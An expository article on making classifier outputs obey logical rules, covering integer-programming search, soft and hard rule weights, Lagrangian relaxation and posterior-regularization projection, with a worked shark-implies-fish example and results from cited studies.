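# Enforcing Logical Rules on the Outputs of Black-Box Models

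## What a logical rule on a model's outputs is

A logical rule on a model's outputs is a statement in formal logic that the model's predictions should satisfy, for example that anything labelled "shark" is also labelled "fish". People write such rules for classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to label new images, sentences or records. The rules come from knowledge of the subject, and ordinary training does not guarantee that a classifier will follow them. Enforcing a rule means changing the predictions, or the model that makes them, so that the predictions comply. Much of this work concerns black-box models, learned models that people use through their outputs (labels, scores or probabilities) because nobody understands the internal computation or the owner gives no access to it.

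The shark rule comes from a survey, *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022), which uses it to describe CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with both specific classes (shark, trout) and broader ones (fish). The survey gives three motives for adding rules to a neural network: better performance, less need for training data, and a guarantee that the outputs comply. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, also hoped to make neural models easier to interpret.

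### A classifier that breaks a rule

Suppose a classifier receives a photograph and returns P(shark) = 0.7 and P(fish) = 0.4. Each label is a separate yes-or-no question, so the two probabilities need not add up to 1. Systems usually turn such probabilities into labels with a threshold, returning every label whose probability exceeds, say, 0.5. Here the system would return "shark" but not "fish".

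The rule concerns combinations of labels, but the classifier returned no probabilities for combinations. The simplest way to get them is to treat the two labels as independent and multiply their probabilities.

| Shark | Fish | Probability | Does "shark implies fish" allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | no |
| no | yes | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | yes |
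| no | no | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | yes |

The most probable outcome is the only one that the rule forbids. The total probability on forbidden outcomes is the violation probability, here 0.42.

The table depends on the assumption that the two labels are independent. Under a different assumption, the same label probabilities could give the forbidden row any probability from 0.3 to 0.6. The two label probabilities conflict with the rule under any assumption, because if every shark were a fish, fish would have to be at least as probable as shark, and 0.4 is less than 0.7.

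Errors of this kind are common in real systems. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, asked models that label images about a million four-choice questions, testing whether they could classify the same picture at several levels of a taxonomy. One model recognised a fish as an anemone fish but not as a vertebrate. On photographs of plants, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picked the right species 62.95% of the time but got every level right only 35.53% of the time. So for about 27 photographs in 100, it named the species correctly but contradicted that answer at a higher level. BioCLIP 2, a specialist biology model, picked the right species 95.26% of the time but contradicted itself on about 57 photographs in 100.

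Li, Zheng and Ling (2026), in *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning*, found a clue to the cause when they trained a model to list a plant's whole classification from its picture. Among the pictures where the model got the species right, the full list was right 79.14% of the time, and this rose to 99.52% when the prompt included the correct species. The model could mostly fill in the higher levels when given the species, but its ordinary answers did not make full use of the link between the species and those levels.

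Models outside biology can break rules even more often. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) gives 243 rules for a set of driving videos with 41 possible labels, including the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. The rules permit about 5 million of the roughly 2.2 trillion label combinations. All six video models tested broke at least one rule in more than 90% of predictions, and the more accurate models did not reliably comply better. In medicine, the chance of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the chance within five. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) trained a separate classifier for each horizon from one to ten years. With neural networks, the predicted risk fell at some point as the horizon lengthened for over 99% of patients.

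Accuracy scores do not measure whether a model's outputs obey logical rules. *Beyond Accuracy* (Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda, 2026) compared models that fill in missing family relations. The neural model CompGCN ranked the right answers higher than UniKER, which combines a neural model with rules (0.912 against 0.874 on a standard ranking score). But CompGCN also broke the strict rules far more often, averaging 426 violations per rule against UniKER's 62.5.

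### Writing a rule down

Propositional logic joins yes-or-no statements with "not", "and", "or" and "implies". The traffic-light rule becomes "not red, or not green". A rule can also have several conditions. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) gives the example that a green light and a clear road together imply that the car can move forward.

An implication is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true, so "shark implies fish" means the same as "not a shark, or a fish". Three of the four rows in the table satisfy this rule, including "neither". A prediction can therefore satisfy the rule and still be wrong, as when a model answers "neither" for a photograph that plainly shows a shark. Delplanque and colleagues give an example in which two models wrongly answer whom Alice married. One model names her brother, which breaks the rule that siblings do not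 marry. The other names a man who is not her husband but whom the rule permits.

First-order logic adds variables, so one rule, such as "for every x, Shark(x) → Fish(x)", can cover many cases. Before a computer can check the rule, it has to replace the variables with particular objects. Each filled-in copy is called a grounding, so three photographs give three groundings of the shark rule. The number of groundings grows faster for rules about relations between objects. Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, use the rule that friends of friends are friends, which has three variables and therefore 2³ = 8 groundings for two people and a million for a hundred.

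The shark rule mentions only outputs. Other rules also depend on the input. Hu and colleagues, for example, use a rule for reviews under which a sentence of the form "A but B" should have the same sentiment as B. *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) covers both kinds by defining a rule as a function C that assigns to each input x a non-empty set C(x) of permitted outputs. For the shark rule, C(x) is the same three rows for every photograph. The set must be non-empty because otherwise no prediction for x would be permitted. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) generates artificial rules for testing, and uses a solver to check this condition before using a rule that mixes inputs and outputs.

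### Hard rules, soft rules and rules about averages

No prediction may break a hard rule, while a soft rule allows exceptions with a penalty set by the rule's weight. Richardson and Domingos define this difference with a probability distribution over possible states of the world. A state that breaks a hard rule has probability zero, but breaking a soft rule only makes a state less probable, by a factor of e raised to the rule's weight for each grounding (specific instance of the rule) it breaks. Their rule that friendless people smoke has weight 2.3, so each friendless non-smoker makes a state about ten times less probable, other things being equal. Hu and colleagues represent both kinds of rule with a confidence value from zero to infinity, where a rule with infinite confidence is hard.

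Whether a rule should be hard depends on whether the true labels always obey it. Wang and colleagues call a rule noisy if the true labels sometimes break it, and they measure the noise as the probability that this happens. Delplanque and colleagues deliberately included such a rule in their family data, the rule that if Y is X's son, then X is Y's father. The data contradict it in 46.7% of the cases they could check, since X may be the mother. By default, they treat a rule as hard only if the data never contradict it. This test is cautious, but its result depends on the quality of the labels. ROAD-R, for example, dropped the rule that nothing can move towards and away from the camera car at once, because a few annotation errors broke it.

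Some rules constrain an average instead of each prediction. *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a program that assigns parts of speech to the words of a sentence, with the rule that the expected number of verbs is at least one. Suppose the program gives probability 0.5 to a reading with two verbs and 0.5 to a reading with none. The expected number is exactly one, so the distribution satisfies the rule even though one of the readings has no verb. Ganchev and colleagues accept this because requiring a verb in every reading would break the simple structure that makes their model fast to compute.

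A requirement on an average can still constrain every possible output. If each output scores 1 when it satisfies the rule and 0 when it does not, then requiring an average score of 1 means that every output with nonzero probability must satisfy the rule.

### Turning a rule into a number

That 0/1 score, or the reverse score with 1 for a violation, is the simplest way to use a rule in a calculation. The violation score averages 0.42 over the table above, which equals the violation probability.

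Soft logic instead assigns each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and computes the truth of a compound statement from its parts. *Solving Fuzzy Satisfiability via Mixed-Integer Non-Linear Programming* (2026) sets out two of the ways to do this, Łukasiewicz logic and product logic. The table applies both logics to a = 0.7 for shark and b = 0.4 for fish.

| Statement | Łukasiewicz logic | Value | Product logic | Value |
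|---|---|---|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a | 0.3 | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| a and b | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.1 | a × b | 0.28 |
| a or b | min(1, a + b) | 1 | a + b − a × b | 0.82 |
| a implies b | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.7 | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a | 0.57 |

When every value is 0 or 1, both columns agree with ordinary logic. For values in between, they differ from each other and from probability. Under independence, the rule holds with probability 0.58, which appears in neither column. The wording of a rule can also matter. In Łukasiewicz logic, "not a shark, or a fish" and "shark implies fish" both have the value 0.7, but in product logic the first has the value 0.4 and the second 0.57. Hu and colleagues add another version of "and", the plain average of the parts, which gives 0.55 here and gives 0.5 when one part is fully true and the other fully false. A degree of truth therefore depends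 on the chosen formula as well as on the model's outputs.

In the running example, the Łukasiewicz implication falls short of full truth by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which is the smallest violation probability that any joint distribution with these two label probabilities can have. Its truth value also falls steadily as shark rises above fish, and *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) says this is why it works well as a training penalty. The implication also allows faster computation. Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015), in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, point out that finding the most probable set of yes-or-no values under many weighted rules is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. If the values may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the problem becomes convex, and standard methods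 solve it efficiently.

Two further quantities do not depend on logic at all. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, q, is from another, p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) × ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The sum runs over all outcomes y. For the shark label alone, let p = (0.7, 0.3) for yes and no, and let q = (0.5, 0.5). Then KL(q‖p) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The order also matters, since swapping p and q gives about 0.082. Ganchev et al. and Hu et al. both use KL divergence to keep a corrected distribution close to the model's own, a step known as projection.

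An expected loss is a loss averaged over inputs. Wang and colleagues define the loss as one minus the probability that the model gives to the true answer. If the photograph shows a shark, which is also a fish, the loss is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. The average of this loss over all inputs is the model's risk. The probability of violating the rule can be averaged in the same way. If three photographs have violation probabilities of 0.42, 0.10 and 0.02, the expected violation is 0.18. This model would meet a limit of 0.2 on that average, even though its most probable output for the first photograph breaks the rule.

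### What each level of access permits

The ways a user can enforce a rule depend on how much of the model they can access. A user who sees only labels can only replace one output with another. Buleshnyi and colleagues define a repair for this case that replaces a forbidden output with the permitted one that differs from it in the fewest labels. In the running example, adding "fish" and removing "shark" each change one label, so they tie, and the labels alone give no reason to prefer either.

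The output probabilities favor "shark and fish", at 0.28, over "neither", at 0.18. With two labels, the most probable permitted row can be read off the table, but with 41 labels, finding it requires a method such as integer programming. The probabilities can also be used to change the whole output distribution, not just the final choice. For instance, *Casper* (2026) describes a layer that takes any network's output probabilities and a set of rules, and guarantees that the result follows the rules. Choosing a row and changing the distribution can both be done without knowing how the network arrived at its probabilities.

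A developer with access to a network's weights (the numbers it learns) and gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would change the loss) can add the expected violation to the training loss, so that the network learns to break the rule less often. Giunchiglia and colleagues, in the ROAD-R work, note that such training doesn't guarantee that the outputs will satisfy the rule, whereas correcting them afterwards does. They recommend the correction to companies that already have a model, possibly a black box, and do not want to modify it. A developer who has all the weights may still not understand what the network computes, so a model can be open to training and still be a black box in the other sense.

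## Searching for the best output the rules allow

The most direct way to enforce rules on a trained model is to leave the model unchanged and restrict its outputs. This form of constrained inference computes the model's scores as usual, discards every output that breaks a rule, and returns the highest-scoring output that remains. For the shark photograph, it discards "shark but not fish" (0.42) and returns "shark and fish" (0.28), which scores higher than "neither" (0.18) and "fish but not shark" (0.12). The method needs only the model's scores, so it works on a black box, and users can add or drop rules without retraining. *Constrained Inference and Decoding for Controlling Natural Language Processing Models* (Meng, 2024) proposes it as a way for people to control language models that have grown too complex to understand.

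For larger problems, such as the driving videos with their 41 labels, a computer needs a way to find the best permitted output without listing every combination.

### Writing rules as inequalities

The usual approach is to turn both the scores and the rules into arithmetic. Let s be 1 if the output includes "shark" and 0 if not, and define f the same way for "fish". Each label's score is the logarithm of its odds, which is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 for shark and ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41 for fish. Adding the scores of the labels set to 1 ranks the four combinations in the same order as their probabilities: 0.85 for "shark but not fish", 0.44 for both, 0 for neither and −0.41 for "fish but not shark".

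The rule "shark implies fish" becomes the inequality −s + f ≥ 0. Only s = 1 and f = 0 violates it, since the left side is then −1. The whole problem is now:

maximise 0.85s − 0.41f, subject to −s + f ≥ 0, with s and f each 0 or 1

Srikumar and Roth (2023), in *The Integer Linear Programming Inference Cookbook*, give the general form, known as a 0–1 integer linear program:

maximise c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + cₙyₙ, subject to a list of linear inequalities, with every yᵢ either 0 or 1

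Here yᵢ is a yes-or-no decision and cᵢ is its score. A higher total score must mean a better output, but the scores do not have to be probabilities.

Any rule in propositional logic fits this form. Srikumar and Roth first rewrite the rule as one or more "or" statements that must all hold. Each "or" statement then becomes an inequality that requires its parts to add up to at least 1, with 1 − y standing for "not y". "Not a shark, or a fish" gives (1 − s) + f ≥ 1, which simplifies to the inequality above. "Not red, or not green" gives (1 − r) + (1 − g) ≥ 1, or r + g ≤ 1. Counting rules are simpler, since "exactly one of these labels" means that the variables add up to 1.

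The same rule can have several encodings. For example, the rule that sharks (s) and trout (t) are both fish (f) can be written as two inequalities, s ≤ f and t ≤ f, or as the single inequality −s − t + 2f ≥ 0. Srikumar and Roth compared such encodings on artificial problems with 5,000 yes-or-no variables. With 100 rules of the form "if all of these hold, then all of those hold", the compact encoding made the solver more than twice as fast.

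### An early test on entities and relations

*A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks* (Roth and Yih, 2004) used integer programming to make the outputs of two text classifiers consistent. One classifier labelled each name in a sentence as a person, a location, an organisation or something else. The other labelled each ordered pair of names with one of five relations, such as "lives in" or "kill", or with none. The rules restricted which kinds of entity each relation could join, so "lives in" needed a person and a location, and "kill" needed two people.

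Roth and Yih trained the two classifiers separately, without the rules. They then searched for the joint labelling with the lowest total penalty, where a label with probability p added −log p and a broken rule added infinity. Even a short sentence has too many labellings to check one by one. Four names make 12 ordered pairs, which gives 4⁴ × 6¹², or about 560 billion, labellings.

The data were 1,437 news sentences, each with at least one relation, containing 5,336 entities and 19,048 entity pairs. Roth and Yih supplied the boundaries of each name, so the classifiers only had to choose labels. Roth and Yih compared the joint search with the separate classifiers and with a pipeline, in which the relation classifier received the predicted entity labels as extra input. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of predicted relations that are correct) and recall (the share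 of true relations that the system finds).

| Relation | Separate classifiers | Pipeline | Joint search with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located in | 48.2 | 51.4 | 56.2 |
| Works for | 46.4 | 47.5 | 52.0 |
| Organisation based in | 50.6 | 49.9 | 51.7 |
| Lives in | 48.3 | 50.6 | 51.6 |
| Kill | 77.6 | 79.6 | 81.7 |

Most of the gain came from removing false relations. For "works for", precision rose from 51.6% with the separate classifiers to 72.9% with the search, while recall fell from 42.1% to 40.4%. The search also improved the entity labels, which the pipeline could not do because it never revises them. The F1 score for locations, for instance, rose from 77.9 to 80.1.

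Roth and Yih also counted how often a system labelled a relation correctly but got one of its entities wrong. This happened in 5% to 25% of cases without the joint search, and never with it. In a final test, they told the system that a sentence contained a killing and asked who killed whom. Adding this fact required one extra equation and no retraining, and raised the F1 score for "kill" to 86.2.

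### From soft rules to hard rules

An infinite cost makes a rule hard. A constrained conditional model allows any cost, so it can handle soft rules as well. Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2012), in *Structured learning with constrained conditional models*, define the score of an output y for an input x as:

score(x, y) = f(x, y) − ρ₁d₁(x, y) − ρ₂d₂(x, y) − …

Here f is the model's own score, dₖ measures how badly the output breaks rule k, and ρₖ is the weight of that rule. The prediction is the output with the highest score.

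In the running example, d is 1 for "shark but not fish" and 0 for everything else, so the forbidden output scores 0.85 − ρ and the best permitted one scores 0.44. When the weight ρ is 0, the rule has no effect. Once ρ passes 0.41, which is ln(0.42/0.28), the prediction switches to "shark and fish", and raising ρ further does not change the prediction for this photograph.

Other photographs may need a larger weight. If P(shark) = 0.95 and P(fish) = 0.10, the forbidden output has probability 0.855 and the best permitted one has 0.095, so the prediction switches only when ρ exceeds ln 9 ≈ 2.2. A weight of 1 would be too small here, though it would correct the prediction for the first photograph. A soft rule changes a prediction only when its weight exceeds the log of the ratio between the probability of the forbidden output and that of the best permitted one.

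An integer program can also include soft rules. Srikumar and Roth add a variable z that equals 1 exactly when the output breaks the rule, and subtract a penalty ρz from the total score.

The weights can come from experts or from data. Chang and colleagues used texts in which every word has a label, and calculated p, the share of words at which the correct labels break a rule. They set the rule's weight to ρ = −ln(p/(1 − p)). A rule broken at 1% of words gets a weight of about 4.6, and a rule that is never broken gets an infinite weight, which makes it a hard rule.

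Chang and colleagues tested the approach by dividing citations into fields such as author, title and date. Their base model was a hidden Markov model, which scores each label using only the word and the previous label. One such model spread the title "Program analysis and specialization for the C programming language" over four fields and labelled "C" as an editor. Adding only the rule that fields may change just at punctuation marks corrected the whole citation.

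With five labelled citations for training, that rule alone raised the share of correctly labelled words from 58.5% to 63.7%, and the full set of 12 rules raised it to 71.6%. With 300 citations, the full set raised the share from 86.7% to 93.9%. More data could not fully replace the rules, because the base model considers only neighbouring labels and so cannot represent a rule such as "each field appears at most once". Even when Chang and colleagues trained the base model on the test citations as well, it labelled only 95.6% of the words in those citations correctly, and adding the rules raised this to 99.2%.

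They also compared soft and hard rules in constraint-driven learning, where models learn from unlabelled text as well as labelled examples. With 300 labelled citations, soft rules gave 94.3% accuracy and hard rules 92.8%. With 100 labelled apartment advertisements, the figures were 82.0% and 79.6%. Some of the correct labels broke the rules, so hard rules made those labels impossible to predict. With only five labelled citations, hard rules did slightly better (78.2% against 77.7%), perhaps because five examples are too few to estimate well how often each rule fails.

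### Finding the best output

Once the scores and rules are written down, a general-purpose program such as Gurobi can search for the best output. Integer programming is NP-hard, but Srikumar and Roth note that solvers are often fast on the problems that arise in practice. Small time savings add up over many inputs. *Learning to Speed Up Structured Output Prediction* (2018) treats the solver as a black box and learns a shortcut from its behaviour. Users can also save time by accepting an answer close to the best. In tests on finding the tree with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points, Meng let the solver stop once it was within a chosen distance of the optimum. This cut the running time considerably, but a loose limit reduced accuracy.

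*GLUECons* (Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues, 2023) compared integer programming at prediction time with two methods that train a network to follow the rules. Its nine tasks included CIFAR-100, the source of the shark example. Integer programming never broke a rule and gave the best results on most tasks. It lost its advantage when the base model's probabilities were very inaccurate, because the search uses those probabilities to choose among the permitted outputs.

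A common shortcut, called **linear relaxation**, is to let each variable take any value between 0 and 1. The result is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. If the solution contains only zeros and ones, it is also the best solution to the original problem. This happens with the shark rule, where the relaxed problem gives s = 1 and f = 1.

The relaxed solution can also contain fractions. Take the compact rule for sharks and trout, −s − t + 2f ≥ 0, and suppose trout has a score of −2. The relaxed solution is s = 1, t = 0 and f = 0.5, which labels the photograph as fully a shark but only half a fish. Its total score is about 0.64, higher than the 0.44 of the best allowed output without fractions. Rounding f down to 0 would break the rule.

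Solvers have two standard ways to deal with this:

- Branch and bound splits the problem on the fractional variable. With f = 0, the rule forces s = 0 and the best score is 0. With f = 1, the best score is 0.44, so the answer is "shark and fish".
- A cutting plane is an extra inequality that excludes the fractional solution but no permitted output. Here s ≤ f does this, and the relaxed problem then gives "shark and fish" directly.

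Roth and Yih never needed either step, because the relaxed problem gave whole numbers in all of the thousands of cases they tried, although no theorem guaranteed this for their rules.

Some search methods build the output one label at a time. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial outputs at each step, which limits memory use but can discard the best answer. Suppose that P(shark) = 0.6, P(fish) = 0.1, and the rule requires anything labeled "shark" to be labeled "fish" too. A beam of one chooses "shark" first, because "not shark" has a probability of only 0.4, and must then add "fish", for a probability of 0.06. The best permitted output is "neither", at 0.36, which a beam of two would have found.

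A* search avoids such mistakes by also estimating how high each partial output could score once completed. Chang and colleagues base this estimate on the best ending when the rules are ignored. Penalties can only lower a score, so the estimate is never too low, and they prove that the search always finds the best output. However, A* can need a lot of memory, so they used beam search in their experiments and found that it performed very well.

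**Lagrangian relaxation.** Another method replaces each rule with a price for breaking it and adjusts the price until the output complies. For the shark rule, it subtracts λ(s − f) from the total, where λ is the price. This lowers the shark score by λ and raises the fish score by λ. The price starts at 0 and, with a step size of 0.2, changes as follows:

| Price λ | Shark score | Fish score | Output | Next price |
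|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | −0.41 | shark but not fish | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | −0.21 | shark but not fish | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | −0.01 | shark but not fish | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.19 | shark and fish | 0.6 |

At each step, the computer solves the problem without enforcing the rules, so it only has to check whether each score is positive. If the penalties stop changing and the output satisfies every rule, that output is the best permitted one. But the process may never reach that point, and a user who stops it early can get an output that still breaks a rule.

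### Rules about a whole set of predictions

Lagrangian relaxation is especially useful when a rule links thousands of predictions. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) used it to stop image models from exaggerating the gender patterns in their training data. In one dataset, the cook was a man in 33% of the training images of cooking, but a trained model predicted a male cook in only 16% of its cooking predictions.

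Zhao and colleagues required the predicted share of men for each activity to stay within 0.05 of the share in the training data. For cooking, the share had to be at least 0.28, which gives the linear inequality M ≥ 0.28(M + W), where M and W are the numbers of men and women predicted. The rule depends on all the predictions for an activity, so the method has to process the whole test set together. One large integer program could express the problem, but they judged it too difficult to solve at that scale.

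Lagrange multipliers split the problem into one small problem per image. A multiplier λ on the cooking rule adds 0.72λ to the score of "man" and subtracts 0.28λ from the score of "woman" in every cooking image. This shifts the gap between the two scores by λ, so the prediction changes from "woman" to "man" only where the model had scored "woman" higher by less than λ. After each pass over the images, the method recounts the predictions and updates the multipliers.

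Zhao and colleagues ran 100 passes on two tasks. The first was to name the activity in an image and who or what plays each part in it, with rules for 212 activities. The second was to list the objects in an image and the person's gender, with rules for 66 objects. In the table, amplification is how much a gender imbalance grows, on average, from the training data to the predictions. The two tasks use different accuracy measures.

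| Test set | Broken rules | Amplification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, original model | 149 | 0.042 | 24.14% |
| Activities, with rules | 102 | 0.025 | 24.01% |
| Objects, original model | 38 | 0.040 | 45.40% |
| Objects, with rules | 16 | 0.021 | 45.38% |

The method cut amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it left many rules broken, including the one for cooking, where the share of men rose only from 16% to 20%. It was least effective for activities with little imbalance in the training data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because of the images themselves, which a correction that ignores each image's content cannot fully address.

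The approach's design also limits it in three ways. The rules preserve the imbalance in the training data, and they rely on the new images resembling the training images. The prediction for one photograph can depend on which other photographs are in the set.

### Changing the weights for each input

Lee, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient-based Inference for Networks with Output Constraints*, developed a related method that adjusts the network itself instead of a price. The network first makes an ordinary prediction, ŷ. If ŷ breaks a rule, the method changes the weights slightly to reduce:

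Ψ(x, ŷ, W′) × g(ŷ) + α‖W − W′‖

Here Ψ is the network's score for the output, g measures how badly the output breaks the rules, and W and W′ are the original and adjusted weights. The first term makes the faulty output less likely, and the second keeps the new weights close to the old ones. The network then predicts again, and the cycle repeats until the output complies or the method reaches its step limit. Each new input starts from the original weights.

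This method requires access to the model's weights and gradients, so it does not work when a user can see only the model's outputs. But the rule can be a black box, because the method needs only the value of g, which could come from an external program such as a compiler.

An advantage of gradient-based inference is that it can revise any part of an output. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a network analysing the grammar of a sentence made a mistake near the beginning but broke a rule only at the end, where one word was left over. A decoder that applied the rules step by step attached that word at the end and kept the original mistake. Gradient-based inference produced a completely correct analysis after 12 steps.

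The method does not guarantee that outputs follow the rules. One of the best grammar networks broke the rules on 187 of 2,415 test sentences, and the method fixed 94% of these. It fixed 70% for the weakest network. On a second task, finding who did what to whom in a sentence, the rules required each labelled phrase to match a phrase in the sentence's grammatical structure. The method fixed only 42% of the faulty sentences, but the overall F1 score rose from 84.40 to 85.63, compared with 84.51 for A* search. The method took 288 minutes on 25,600 examples, compared with 377 for A* and 109 for ordinary prediction.

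Incomplete enforcement helped when the rules were unreliable. When Lee and colleagues used noisy rules, the F1 score fell to 77.48 with A* but rose slightly, to 84.87, with gradient-based inference, which did not fully enforce the rules.

### When the rules leave no output

Hard rules can contradict each other. For example, a user who knows that a photograph shows a shark might set s = 1, while another rule sets f = 0 because photographs from this folder contain no fish. No output can satisfy both of these and "shark implies fish", so an exact solver reports that the problem is infeasible instead of returning a prediction.

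One remedy is to make at least one of the conflicting rules soft, so the solver can return the output with the best balance of score and penalties. Some implementations can hide the conflict, though. Roth and Yih used a very large number in place of an infinite cost, and a program written this way returns an output even when hard rules contradict each other. The developer has to check the total cost to notice that the output breaks one of them.

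Some conflicts between rules forbid only some of the outputs. If someone adds "shark implies not fish" by mistake, the two shark rules together forbid every output that contains "shark". The problem still has a solution, so the solver gives no warning and returns "neither" (0.18), even though the model assigns a 70% probability to the photograph showing a shark.

Srikumar and Roth describe a test that catches both kinds of error. It fixes the variables to the correct labels of each training example and runs the solver to check whether the rules allow them. If the problem is infeasible for any example, the rules do not fit the data. The developer can then correct the rule, make it soft, or keep it and accept that the system will never predict the correct labels for such cases.

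Rules about averages can also be impossible to meet when the set is small. If a model finds only three images of an activity, the share of men among them must be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so no choice of genders would bring it within 0.05 of one half.

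## Adjusting output probabilities to satisfy rules

A search returns one permitted output and discards the other probabilities. For the shark photograph, it returns "shark and fish" but not how probable that answer is once the rule applies. Another approach keeps a whole distribution. Its projection step replaces the output posterior p, the model's probability distribution over possible outputs given the input, with the closest distribution q that satisfies the rules.

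The best-known version is posterior regularization, which Ganchev and colleagues developed for training language-processing models on text with few or no labels. The projection requires only the model's output probabilities p, so a user can also apply it to a black-box model that returns them.

### Which distributions satisfy the rules

Posterior regularization expresses each rule as a limit on an average. A constraint feature φ(x, y) measures some property of an output y for an input x, and a bound b limits the expected value of that feature under q. The permitted distributions form a set:

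Q = { q : E_q[φ(x, y)] ≤ b }

For the shark rule, φ is 1 for "shark but not fish" and 0 for every other output, so E_q[φ] is the probability of violating the rule. Setting b = 0 makes the rule a hard constraint, while b = 0.1 allows a violation probability of up to 0.1. A rule that sets a minimum needs a change of sign, so for "at least one verb", φ is minus the number of verbs and b is −1. With several rules, φ and b become lists with one entry per rule.

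The set Q must contain at least one distribution, which is hard to guarantee when there are many rules. Ganchev and colleagues therefore allow slack, a total amount by which the expected values may exceed their bounds:

Q = { q : E_q[φ(x, y)] − b ≤ ξ for some ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε }

Here ξ lists the excess for each rule, ‖ξ‖ measures the size of that list, and ε is the total allowed. With a single rule, slack has the same effect as a looser bound, so b = 0 with ε = 0.1 gives the same set as b = 0.1 without slack. With several rules, ε is shared among them. If ‖ξ‖ is the sum of the excesses, one rule can take up all of ε or several can divide it. A developer can also penalize slack instead of fixing ε, and for every ε some penalty leads to the same trained model.

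### Deriving the projection

The projection is the member of Q with the smallest KL(q‖p). The order of q and p matters because a hard rule sets some probabilities in q to zero, which would make KL(p‖q) infinite whenever p gave those outputs any probability. KL(q‖p) is infinite only if q gives some probability to an output that has zero probability under the model's distribution p, so the projection always leaves such outputs at zero.

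The derivation uses Lagrange multipliers, the same kind of prices as in Lagrangian relaxation. Leaving out slack, it attaches a price λ ≥ 0 to each rule and another multiplier, γ, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1:

L = Σ q(y) ln( q(y)/p(y) ) + λ·( Σ q(y)φ(y) − b ) + γ( Σ q(y) − 1 )

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each q(y) is zero:

ln q(y) + 1 − ln p(y) + λ·φ(y) + γ = 0

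Solving for q(y), and choosing γ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives:

q(y) = p(y) × exp(−λ·φ(y)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ p(y) × exp(−λ·φ(y))

The projection multiplies each probability by a factor that shrinks as the output breaks the rules more badly, then rescales the results. If two outputs have the same feature values, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

The right prices are still unknown. Substituting the formula for q back into L leaves a problem in λ alone, called the dual:

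maximise −b·λ − ln Z(λ), subject to λ ≥ 0

The original problem has one unknown for each possible output, while the dual has one for each rule. For the driving videos in ROAD-R, the dual has 243 unknowns instead of about 2.2 trillion, although Z(λ) is still a sum over every output. Adding slack only subtracts ε times a measure of the size of λ from the dual objective.

The slope of the dual with respect to each multiplier λ is E_q[φ] − b, the amount by which the rule's expected value under the current q exceeds its bound. An algorithm can therefore start with λ = 0, raise the multiplier of any rule whose expected value is too high, and lower it when the value falls below the bound. A rule whose expected value under p is already below the bound can end up with a multiplier of zero. Because KL divergence is strictly convex, only one distribution in Q is closest to p.

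Hu and Xing (2023), in *Toward a 'Standard Model' of Machine Learning*, trace this method to the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most uncertain distribution that fits the known facts. If p gives every output the same probability, the two methods give the same q, because minimising KL(q‖p) then maximises the uncertainty of q.

### Projecting the shark photograph

In the running example, only "shark but not fish" has φ = 1, so Z(λ) = 0.58 + 0.42e^(−λ). To limit the violation probability to 0.1, the price must satisfy:

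0.42e^(−λ) / (0.58 + 0.42e^(−λ)) = 0.1

This gives e^(−λ) ≈ 0.153 and λ ≈ 1.87. The KL divergence, KL(q‖p), is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.42) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.58) ≈ 0.25. The dual value is also −0.1 × 1.87 − ln 0.644 ≈ 0.25.

A hard rule requires a violation probability of zero, which no finite λ achieves. As λ grows, the forbidden probability shrinks towards zero and q approaches the permitted probabilities divided by their total, 0.58. This limit is the model's distribution conditional on the rule being true. Conditioning multiplies each permitted probability by 1/0.58, so the KL divergence from the model's original distribution is −ln 0.58 ≈ 0.545.

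| Limit on violation | Price λ | Shark and fish | Shark only | Fish only | Neither | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.280 | 0.420 | 0.120 | 0.180 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.314 | 0.350 | 0.134 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 1.87 | 0.434 | 0.100 | 0.186 | 0.279 | 0.252 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.483 | 0 | 0.207 | 0.310 | 0.545 |

The penalty affects the ranking of outputs the same way the weight of a soft rule does in a search, so the forbidden output again stops ranking first at a penalty of 0.41.

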